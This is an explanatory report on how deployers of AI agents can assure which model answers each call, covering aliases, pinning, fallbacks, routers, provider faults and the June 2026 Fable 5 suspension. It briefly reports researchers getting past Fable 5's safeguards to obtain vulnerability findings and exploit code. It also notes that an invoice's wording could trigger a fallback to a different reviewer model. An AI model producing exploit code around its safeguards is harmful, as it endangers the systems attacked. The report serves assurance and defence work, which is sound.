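# Assuring which models an AI agent system may use: model substitution and evaluation gates

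## What has to be assured when an agent calls a model?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and uses software tools to take them over several steps. For example, an agent might read a complaint, look up the order, work out a refund and send it. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

The model is only one part of an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a callable function that takes text, images or video and returns an output. The rest of the agent is the code around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness assembles the instructions and history for each call, lists the available tools, runs whichever tool the model's output names, stores the results and ends the run. *MedicalHarness* (2026) writes an agent as a pair (m, h), where m is the model and h is the harness. Anthropic,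 which develops the Claude models, likewise treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model together.

The term "harness" is not yet used consistently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) aims to clarify terms that practitioners were mixing up, and *HarnessX* (2026), which describes a system for assembling harnesses, counts the choice of models as part of the harness. Keeping the model m separate from the harness h makes it easier to ask what happens when m changes and h stays the same.

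The deployer is the organisation that builds or runs an agent and is responsible for its actions. The provider serves the model that the agent calls, usually over an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). They are often different companies, in which case the deployer is responsible for decisions that come from software it cannot inspect.

For example, a company might use an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent's harness calls a model in three roles. The data extractor receives a scanned invoice and returns the supplier, bank account, amount and due date. The planner receives those fields and picks the next step, such as matching the invoice to a purchase order, querying a discrepancy or proposing a payment. The reviewer receives the proposed payment, the invoice and the company's rules, and answers "approve" or "reject". The harness releases money only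 if the reviewer approves. One model could fill all three roles, or each role could use a model from a different provider.

The roles fail in different ways. If the extractor misreads a digit in an account number, the money goes to the wrong person. If the planner skips the check for duplicates, the system pays twice. A reviewer that approves too readily lets both errors through. A model's good record in extraction is therefore weak evidence that it will review well.

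Swapping the model in any of these roles may take one changed line of configuration. In *HarnessX*, a model configuration records which model serves each role and what the fallback is. Two agents that differ only in this configuration run the same pipeline, "with behavior differing only in model responses". For the invoice agent, those responses supply the account number and the amount, so swapping the model could change either.

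### From a name to a set of weights

Suppose the reviewer is configured to use `gpt-5.6`. The harness sends a request containing that name, the instructions, the proposed payment and some settings. The request may pass through a gateway, a service that carries all of the deployer's model calls and can replace the name. At the provider, `gpt-5.6` is an alias, a name that the provider can point at another model without the caller changing anything. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), it routes to `gpt-5.6-sol`. The provider's servers then pick a machine that holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and run the model at some numerical precision, with some amount of reasoning and some rule for picking each next token (a word or piece of a word). Safety filters may also check the request or the answer, and what the harness receives depends on all of these steps.

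The form of a model's name is a poor guide to whether it always refers to the same version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that before the Claude 4.6 generation, a snapshot (one fixed version of a model) had a date in its name, and the short name without the date was an alias. From 4.6 on, the short name refers to the snapshot itself. Google uses four kinds of name for its Gemini models: stable, preview, latest and experimental.

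| Name in the code | What it stands for | Can it move? |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | The most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, it is an alias |
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | One snapshot | No: Anthropic promises the same weights and configuration for the life of the name |
| `gpt-5.6` | `gpt-5.6-sol` | It is an alias |
| `chat-latest` | The latest model in ChatGPT | Yes: OpenAI moved it four times between late June and late November 2026 |
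| `gemini-3.5-flash` | A specific stable model | Google says stable models "usually don't change" |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | The newest release of the Flash variation | Yes, at each new release, after two weeks' notice by email |

Pinning means calling a named model snapshot instead of an alias that may later point to a different one. It is the obvious first precaution, but it does not hold the whole system constant. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the name and weights stay the same, and that these updates occasionally produce "minor differences" in behaviour.

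Some of these changes have been more than minor. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It kept both model names the same and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the invoice agent had used GPT-6 Sol for every role, its extractor, which reads scans, would probably have improved that day, and the extractor's old test results would no longer have described the model service it was using. The fix would not have affected the planner or the reviewer if they worked from text alone.

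Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that in August 2025 some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine load-balancing change. The routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later turns tended to go there too.

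Numerical precision caused a separate problem. The models computed the probability of each next token in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler moved some operations to 32-bit. The operations then produced different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes that token was dropped from consideration. When Anthropic rewrote the code to fix this, it removed an old workaround, which exposed another bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

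Providers also decide which settings a caller may change. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature (which controls randomness), so a deployer who tuned that value on an older model can't carry it over. A model name may also refer to a model combined with a harness. In November 2026 OpenAI released names such as `gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare`, which pair a model with a harness for clinical questions and, for web searches, a dedicated index of medical sources.

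A safety filter can change which model answers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that classifiers on several Claude models can decline a request and that, if the deployer has switched on fallback, a different model then answers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes safety checks that rerouted some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

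The deployer also has to assure its own side of the call, including the system prompt and reasoning settings. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse, although the API beneath it was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. One lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Another had a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The third added a line asking for shorter text to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every call. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression from that line, but a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

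"The model" can mean the name in the configuration, the snapshot, the weights at a given precision, or the whole service that turns a request into text. Researchers have to separate these to make clean comparisons. When *MedicalHarness* swaps harnesses, it holds the model checkpoint and the serving stack fixed as separate items, and it treats prompts, retry rules and sampling fields as part of the harness. A deployer who calls a hosted model can fix the harness and pin the snapshot, but cannot fix the serving stack in the same way.

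### The claim, taken apart

The invoice company wants to be able to say that every call in a role is answered by a model version it has approved for that role, based on evidence from this harness, and that the evidence is still valid.

"For that role" rules out approving a model once for the whole company, and "from this harness" rules out relying on a public benchmark or a colleague's good experience with another agent. How much the harness matters seems to depend on what one measures. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a study in which changing the harness altered the tokens used per solved task by up to 40-fold while pass rates changed little. It also cites a training method whose gains for the same model ranged from 0.6 points in one harness to 22.6 in another. Evidence from another harness might be enough for a deployer who needs only a rough pass rate, but probably not for one who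 needs to know how the reviewer behaves when a tool returns an error.

People forget that evidence must be "still valid", and it can expire even when the model hasn't changed. The image fix would have invalidated the extractor's evidence, as would a rewritten system prompt or a batch of invoices from a country whose layouts nobody had tested. FINOS, an industry body for open-source software in finance, lists a related threat in its catalogue for multi-agent systems, in which users find new applications for an agent and nobody re-evaluates it for those applications.

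A little notation shows where the claim can break. Let $A$ be the company's list of approved versions for a role, in the present harness and at the present time. Let $v$ be the version that answers a call, and $n$ the name that the response reports. The company wants $v \in A$, and it wants the entries in $A$ to deserve their place. But it never observes $v$. It observes $n$. So it needs three things to hold:

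- Approval: every version in $A$ has passed suitable tests, and the results still apply.
- Enforcement: $n \in A$ for every answer that the harness acts on.
- Identity: $n$ is the true name of $v$.

Approval fails when the tests were too easy, out of date or designed for a different job. Later controls cannot correct this, because even a perfectly enforced list will let the agent use any badly chosen model on it. FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning* calls for the institution to formally choose a version for each application as the approved baseline, and to test and approve any successor before it replaces that version.

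Enforcement fails when the list is sound but the system doesn't follow it. This can happen when someone edits the configuration or a fallback switches the model. For example, the reviewer might run on Claude Fable 5 with fallback switched on and receive a security firm's invoice for "exploit development". Anthropic acknowledges that benign cybersecurity work can trigger its cyber classifier. If the invoice triggers it, the classifier blocks the request and another Claude model reviews the payment.

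Anthropic's response includes the name of the model that answered, but the harness has to read it in the right place. If a fallback model takes over partway through a streamed answer, the opening event will already have given the name of the model originally requested, so code that checks only that event logs the wrong reviewer. For about an hour after that, later turns of the conversation may go straight to the fallback model without the marker that shows a handover. Anthropic lets deployers name their own fallback, so a deployer can avoid most of these problems by choosing one from the approved list and holding any payment whose reviewer isn't on that list.

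Identity fails when the name in the response is wrong. Reading logs more carefully doesn't help, since the logs repeat the name.

### Identity, behaviour and intent

Model identity matters even to a company that cares only whether its invoices get paid correctly, because tests only sample behaviour. Suppose the reviewer model handled 300 test invoices correctly. That result is evidence about next month's invoices only if whatever handles them is the same, in relevant respects, as the model that was tested. Without assurance of this, the company would have to keep testing the live system, and even then each result would apply only to the moment the test ran.

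Identity alone doesn't guarantee behaviour either. Anthropic's faulty sampling code produced wrong answers from the right weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the model that a customer expects as a probability distribution over outputs, $P_{spec}(y|x)$ for a prompt $x$. The sampling bug counts as substitution if the term means any departure from that distribution, but not if it means running other weights. The reverse case is worse for the invoice company, because a different model could match the approved one on all 300 test invoices but differ on an invoice outside the test set that carries a forged change of bank details.

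The mismatch can be accidental or deliberate, and either the provider or an adversary can cause it. The paper's formal statement covers a provider that uses another model "intentionally or unintentionally", and its examples include replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one from the same family. FINOS lists accidental and hostile mismatches as separate threats. In silent drift, a provider retrains or re-prompts a model, or changes its defaults, without telling anyone. In supply-chain tampering, adversaries alter weights, firmware or software libraries in the provider's pipeline. The FINOS catalogue gives no frequencies, so a deployer can't use it to decide which threat to spend more on.

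Honest mistakes and deliberate substitution call for different defences. A provider that makes an honest mistake usually still returns the model's true name or publishes a notice later, and good records let the deployer work out which payments to recheck. A provider that saves money by serving a smaller model has an incentive to return the name the customer ordered, as does an intruder who wants a lenient reviewer. Checking the answers for a change of style is less reliable than having a trustworthy name. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that methods that rely solely on output behaviour or style often perform poorly against realistic substitution, and that many of the alternatives need access to a model's internals, which hosted services don't offer. A deployer worried about dishonesty therefore needs evidence of the model's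 identity that the provider can't simply write into the response.

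## How do agent systems separate the application from the model, and why?

One line of configuration can change the invoice agent's reviewer because several layers of software stand between the agent's code and the provider. Each layer hides some difference between models, so the code above it can stay the same when the model changes.

### Adapters, role names and gateways

The layer closest to the provider is the adapter, which translates requests and answers between the harness's format and the provider's. Most providers expect roughly the same things (a list of messages, a list of tools, some settings) but differ in the details. For example, when the planner asks for a purchase order, the harness looks it up and returns the result to the model in a message. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) describes how the conventions for this message differ. OpenAI's API gives it a dedicated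 "tool" role, and Gemini's gives it a "function" role. The protocol itself, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, uses a "user" message that must contain only the result. The adapter rewrites the message for whichever provider receives it.

An adapter can't translate a setting that the target interface lacks. OpenAI's API lets a caller stop the model from requesting several tools at once, but the Model Context Protocol leaves that option out of its core. If the company had relied on this option to make the planner finish the duplicate check before proposing a payment, an adapter that dropped it would let the next model request both at once. The harness would raise no error because every message would still be valid.

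The configuration above the adapter assigns a model to each role, so the harness's code only has to refer to "reviewer". In NeMo Switchyard, an open-source routing library from NVIDIA, for example, each model has a "semantic name", which separate software translates into a provider's address and model ID. A team can then update the model or change provider without changing the code that uses the name. The name "reviewer" doesn't show which tests the model behind it has passed, so someone has to record that elsewhere.

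A company with many agents may send all their model calls through a gateway, as *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes. The gateway can hold the providers' access keys, log the calls and change the model for every agent at once. It is therefore a convenient place to enforce a list of approved models, but one edit there can also change an agent's model without its owner knowing.

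### Changing models in the middle of a task

Gateways often contain a router, which chooses a model for each request. Shivam, in *AI agents are changing how companies choose which AI model*, distinguishes a router from an orchestrator, which decides which agent acts next, when to call a tool and when the task is done. Google Cloud has put a router into its API Gateway, so an application there can send a request before the model that will handle it has been chosen.

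Routing can help because the best model overall is rarely the best at everything. In NVIDIA's example from Terminal-Bench Hard, a benchmark of computer tasks, DeepSeek V4 had the highest overall accuracy, but Kimi K2.6 suited the machine-learning tasks better and a Qwen model did better in mathematics and science. Many steps in an agent's run are also easy enough for a cheap model.

Switchyard accepts a request in OpenAI's or Anthropic's format, converts it to an internal format, picks a model, sends the request on and converts the answer back. It can pick the model in several ways:

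- The classifier has a language model read the request and choose a model, which then keeps the session for later turns.
- The escalation router starts every conversation on a cheaper model. A second model judges progress turn by turn and moves the session to a stronger model if the difficulty persists.
- The stage router looks at the agent's recent tool activity. Severe errors, repeated unproductive work or long exploration push the next turn towards the stronger model, while steady edits favour the cheaper one, especially once tests pass. If the signals are unclear, it can ask a judge model before using its default.
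- The prefill router needs training. It reads a model's internal activity as that model processes the prompt, predicts how likely each candidate is to succeed, and weighs this against cost or speed.

NVIDIA publishes results from two partners. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, ran 145 multi-turn tasks five times, with the escalation router choosing between Claude Opus 4.8 and NVIDIA's lightweight Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Compared with using only Opus 4.8, costs fell by 74% and accuracy fell by about 6 points. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, used stage routing between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K2.7 and scored 50.6% on its own coding benchmark, at a mean cost of $3.11. NVIDIA puts that within 2.8 points of Opus 5 alone, at about 28% lower cost. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the saving per solved task is about 24%. NVIDIA has also claimed frontier-level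 accuracy at roughly a third of the cost of Opus 4.8, but Shivam notes that this figure comes from internal benchmarks, not an independent audit. Because NVIDIA promotes the router and chose which results to publish, they are better evidence that large savings are possible than of what another deployer would save.

In LangChain's test, only 7% of the calls went to Opus 4.8. A deployer who had evaluated the agent with Opus alone would have had evidence about only a small fraction of what the agent did. Testing each model separately wouldn't be enough either. If the invoice agent's purchase-order lookup fails three times, a stage router may switch to a stronger planner, which continues from a half-finished history that another model wrote. Most test invoices go smoothly, so a test set might contain few such handovers.

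The deployer therefore also has to test the routing policy, and retest it when one of the models changes. NVIDIA's *Switchyard* documentation explains how to run existing benchmarks against a router as if it were a single model, without changing the harness. Switchyard also records which model it selected and why, which a deployer would need to find the handovers afterwards.

Some engineers still avoid mid-task switching in production. Sudhanshu Bist of Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, told VentureBeat that he would let a small model finish a larger model's work in an open-source coding challenge, but in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

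### When a tool needs a model of its own

Sometimes a tool needs a language model to do its job. For example, the invoice agent might use a tool server (a program that offers tools to agents) to check contract terms, and the server might need a model to summarise a long contract first. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server can request that model call from the client, which is the application that called the server. This is called sampling.

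The specification of July 28, 2026 still allows sampling but deprecates it, which means new software should not adopt it. In this version, the client calls the tool, and the server replies that it needs input and includes a request for a model call. The client should give a person the chance to refuse. It then picks a model, gets the answer and repeats the original tool call with the answer attached.

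The server can state preferences but can't require a particular model. It gives three numbers between 0 and 1 for the importance of cost, speed and intelligence, and may add hints such as `claude-3-sonnet`, which the client matches against parts of model names. In the specification's example, a client without access to Claude might map that hint to `gemini-1.5-pro`. The client may also change or ignore the server's system prompt without notifying the server. The result includes the name of the model used, so the server's author can discover a substitution only after it has happened.

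The contract server uses a model supplied by the invoice company, so the company can apply its list of approved models to the server's calls. The drawback for the server's author is that a prompt written for one model may run on another, unknown one.

Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argues for dropping the feature because few clients supported it, it was complex to build, and attackers could use it to insert instructions or extract data. Servers can instead call a provider directly, with full control over the model. The feature can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after July 28, 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

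When the contract server calls a model directly, the server's author, rather than the deployer, picks the model and can change it, and the company's configuration need not mention it. This kind of indirect use seems to be common. Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026) reports on the security firm Snyk's analysis of 3,044 enterprise environments and 1.39 million code repositories. Nearly half of the companies had no declared AI model in their code and used AI through third-party services, packages and tools. Snyk sells software for finding such use, and a company may list its models outside its code, but a search of the code for model names would have found nothing in those companies.

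### Why deployers want to replace models

Price is one reason to switch models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1. A deployer might save more by moving to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Vercel, which runs a gateway for developers, reported in September 2026 that such models handled 56% of the tokens on its gateway for 14% of the spending. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* reports that the average price per token there had fallen by 23.2%, the third monthly fall in a row.

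New capability is another reason to change models. Vercel's November report puts the "half-life" of a model's use at about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. More than half of language-model requests went to models less than two months old, and within a month of a model's peak, three in four of the teams using it had switched to another, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. Six in ten switched to a different lab. Clubic cautions that the data cover only Vercel's customers, who use a product designed to make switching easy. The figures also don't distinguish a developer trying a new coding assistant from a company changing the model it uses to pay suppliers.

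A deployer can't keep a provider-hosted model forever, even if they are happy with its price and quality. Providers retire models, and calls to a retired snapshot fail, so pinning a snapshot only delays its replacement. Providers usually give notice before retiring a model, which lets the deployer test a successor while the old model still works.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

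In June 2026, deployers lost access to two models with almost no notice. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

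On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign national employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone the same night, while its other models kept working.

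The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) also mentions warnings from other companies.

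Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that a narrow way around the safeguards didn't justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic also ran its own tests, though it had an obvious interest in the result. In those tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit.

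On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which Engadget put at about 100. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Fable 5 remained restricted. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* (Financial Express), citing the *New York Times*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country. Access returned on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

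The restored Fable 5 had the same name but a new safety classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases and flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 receives the blocked requests. A deployer who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have needed to repeat at least some of those tests.

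Software companies that offered Fable 5 to their customers responded in different ways. Less than six hours after the directive, Notion, which makes workplace software, announced that custom agents set to Fable 5 would use Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026), a copy of Notion's status notice. The agents could keep running, but on a model their owners had not chosen. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records that requests for Fable 5 failed when sent through the gateway run by Netlify, a web host. A gateway can redirect calls to another model, but someone has to configure where it sends them.

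Agents can also stay redirected after the emergency ends. Cosmic, a content-management software vendor, warned in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that agents rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay there after July 1 unless their owners switched them back.

The practical damage was probably limited, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days and the older models were still available. Losing a model that agents had relied on for a year would be more disruptive. Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* took the episode as a reason to build systems that can change models.

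### What stays fitted to the old model

An application that can send requests to another model may still not work with it. In October 2026 VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. Marshall reports that 47% said yes. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering beyond the change itself, including 36% who needed over a month. Only 13% said the swap took almost no effort.

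For 55% of the companies that swapped models, the new model performed as well as the old one or better. The other 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the original model.

These percentages probably come from a small number of respondents. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that the June wave of the same survey had 101 respondents, and warns that the samples are self-selected and that some findings should be treated as directional. If the October wave was about that size, about 47 respondents had swapped a model and six of them found it nearly effortless. The 45% would then have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, even if the sample were random. The finding that swaps often take weeks would still hold, but it would be hard to say whether more or fewer than half go badly.

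VentureBeat also didn't ask why companies swapped models, what they reworked or whether they used a gateway, so the survey can't show whether better interfaces reduce the work. Companies may have spent some of those weeks testing, which a careful company would want to do even if the new model turned out to need no changes.

Prompts may need rework when the model changes. Suppose the old planner queried suppliers too often, so an engineer added "query the supplier only when necessary" to its instructions. A new planner that already sends few queries might stop sending them altogether when given the same instruction. Tool descriptions can cause the same problem, because the model uses them to decide which tool to call. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, warns in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* that even models from the same provider may interpret a prompt differently.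 He advises keeping prompts simple and precise, and splitting an agent into several functions where necessary.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a company's own examples. It changes only that model's weights, so the company has to repeat it for the next model. In internal tests, PayPal fine-tuned a small model for a shopping agent, and accuracy improved, but not enough. Ren Zhang, its head of AI product, told VentureBeat that PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because each new model would need the work again. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, also tie a system to a model. Embeddings from two different models generally aren't comparable, so a company that switches embedding models has to process every stored document again.

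Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-management software company Box, thinks the harness matters more than the choice among current frontier models. Swapping models can still go badly, because engineers will have adjusted the harness to suit the old one. Box now tests models and harnesses in combination.

Tests make a swap safer, but engineers may have fitted them to the old model too. Kimberly Bloomston of 6sense, which sells software for revenue teams, told IT Brew that her company's collection of evaluations turns a swap "from a leap of faith into a regression test". She also listed evaluation history among the hardest things to move. A test that requires the old planner's exact sequence of tool calls could fail a new planner that makes the right payment through different calls. If engineers added a test each time the old model made a mistake, the collection will cover that model's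 weaknesses thoroughly but may cover few of the new model's.

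## How can an unevaluated model enter a running system?

A planned swap gives the deployer a chance to test the new model, but many model changes don't. An engineer edits a setting to get past an outage, a provider reconfigures its servers, or the company that supplies the contract-checking tool changes the model inside it. The invoice agent then keeps running with a model that nobody has tested in its role. The table below sorts these routes by who makes the change.

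| Who | What happens | What the deployer can see | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | An engineer edits the model name | The edit, and a new name in responses | Review of configuration changes; a block on unapproved names |
| Deployer | The agent calls an alias, and the alias moves | Often a new snapshot name in responses | Pinning |
| Deployer | A router or fallback list picks an untested model | The answering model's name, in the response or the router's log | Approval of every model on the list |
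| Provider | A safety filter passes the request to another model | The answering model's name, sometimes only in a log | A fallback that the deployer has approved, or none |
| Provider | The provider retires the model | An announced date, then errors or a redirection | Tests of the successor before that date |
| Provider | An update or fault changes behaviour under the same name | Different answers, and perhaps a later notice | Repeated tests of the live service |
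| Third party | A reseller serves a different model | The name that the deployer ordered | Buying through a documented channel; tests of identity |
| Third party | An intruder controls the gateway | Whatever the intruder lets through | Limits on who can change the gateway; comparing its logs with the provider's usage records |
| Third party | A stranger takes over a model's name on a public hub | The expected name | Loading one fixed version, or a private copy |
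| Supplier of a tool or product | The supplier changes its own model | Often nothing | A contractual duty to give notice; tests of the whole agent |

### Changes the deployer makes

Suppose the planner's provider has an outage, and the engineer on call switches the planner to another company's model. Invoice processing resumes, so nobody switches the planner back. If the company running the planner keeps its configuration alongside its code, it can require a second person to review the edit. An edit made on a gateway's settings page may bypass that review.

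When a system calls a model by an alias, the provider can point that alias to a different model without anyone at the deploying company editing anything. The deployer still chose to call a name that the provider could reassign.

Fallback lists are risky because the models on them rarely run. An engineer adds a second model in case of an outage and gives it a quick trial. Its first extended use may come months later during an incident, when people have little time to read its answers and the prompts may have changed since the trial.

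These routes probably let in more untested models than fraud or sabotage, since a busy engineer can let one in by mistake. Researchers have mostly measured fraud and sabotage.

### Filters and retirements

On Anthropic's API, a safety filter passes a flagged request to another model only if the deployer has turned on fallback. In the Claude apps, Anthropic switches models by default, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that produced it.

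A deployer who turns on fallback can name up to three models or enter the word `default`. With `default`, Anthropic picks the fallback according to the type of danger flagged, and it can later change its choice without the deployer editing anything. Anthropic doesn't publish these choices in its list of models, so the deployer learns which model is the fallback from a response. For the invoice company, `default` would let Anthropic decide which model may review a payment. The feature has also spread. Anthropic's page on refusals covered only Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and six models by November.

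Text written by an outsider can trigger the switch to a fallback model, because the checks in the Claude apps cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connected services. If the API's checks work the same way, the wording of an invoice could determine which model reviews it. When a filter stops a streamed answer midway, the fallback model also has less information than the first model, because it receives the text so far but not the first model's reasoning.

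The deployer's choice of platform also affects whether an evaluation covers the fallback model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* documents that its evaluation tool, Inspect, ignores the fallback setting, with a warning, for models on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. An evaluation on one of those clouds would record a refusal where the live agent, on Anthropic's own API, would get an answer from a second model.

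When OpenAI began rerouting flagged GPT-5.3-Codex requests to GPT-5.2, request logs showed which model answered, but only an early test version of its command-line tool displayed a message. On February 12, 2026, a paying user noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found that a December snapshot of GPT-5.2 was answering, according to the post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). Developers who call the API directly may get an error instead, according to a passage from OpenAI quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. An error stops the agent, but it can't be mistaken for the approved model's output.

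It is hard to say how often filters change the model. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. It also cites Mike Famulare, a disease researcher at the Gates Foundation, who reported being switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, once after typing only "hello!". If both reports are right, the fallback can be the usual model for some users even when the average is low.

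Retirement is easier to plan for. Anthropic promises on its *Claude Fable 5* page not to retire that model before June 9, 2027, a year after its release. Once calls to the model start failing, the danger is a hurried edit like the one on Friday. A product built on the API can instead redirect its users, as Notion did when Fable 5 went offline.

A model's retirement date can also differ by channel. By June 2, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, and a user of its developer forum asked for the model's return that day (KenkoGeek, 2026). GitHub still offered the model in late July (GitHub, 2026). A deployer therefore needs the retirement date for the service it uses.

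### Changed behaviour under an unchanged name

The three serving faults in Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem show how much a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic published the dates and causes of the faults and the share of traffic each one affected, which providers rarely do.

The misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests began on August 5 and grew much worse on August 29. On August 25, a separate misconfiguration began giving high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer. Some English prompts produced Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The faulty sampling code followed within a day.

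Customers' exposure to the faults depended on where they bought the model. Misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults didn't affect those platforms. A company that tested a model on Bedrock and then ran it on Anthropic's API would have been relying on test results from a service that was working much better.

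About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted was far lower, because agents make many calls. Suppose the invoice agent made six Sonnet 4 calls per invoice. If each call had an independent 0.8% risk of being misrouted, about 5% of invoices would include a misrouted call. At a 16% risk, about 65% would. Because the routing was sticky, the fault would have affected fewer invoices than this, but more of the calls within each affected invoice.

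The company would have had trouble noticing because every response carried the right model name. A check for unexpected characters would have caught the Thai text, and Anthropic has since added one to its deployment process. The misrouting was harder to spot. If the company had rerun its 300 test invoices in early August, with one reviewer call each, it would have encountered the fault two or three times, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

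Anthropic took weeks to find the causes even though it had full access to its own servers. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic told customers on September 12 that it had found the root causes, according to its status page *Model output quality* (2025). It published the full explanation on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that it will now run quality evaluations continuously on production systems.

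The re-approval that FINOS requires for each new model version would not have helped, because none of these faults changed the version.

It is harder to show that a provider has updated a model on purpose without saying so. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave several Claude models 25 programming prompts. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They thought this suggested a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure, but the evidence is weak. They ran each prompt only three to five times, used the web interface, which doesn't show exact versions, and acknowledge that normal randomness can cause such differences.

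Chishti and colleagues cite an older and better-known result from Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Extra formatting around correct code could explain some of the fall, but it would also break a harness that runs the output unedited.

### Resellers, gateways and public hubs

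A reseller can supply a different model under the name the deployer requested. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, study what they call shadow APIs, which are services that sell access to well-known models, including in countries that the official provider doesn't serve. These services use their own credentials and don't document where requests go.

The researchers found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. They started with 92 projects that used language-model APIs, drawn from two 2024 conferences, and found that 21 called at least one shadow API. Individuals who don't clearly identify themselves run 15 of the 17 services. Most of the papers' authors work in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. A large company elsewhere would have less reason to use these services, though one of its contractors or tool suppliers might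 use them.

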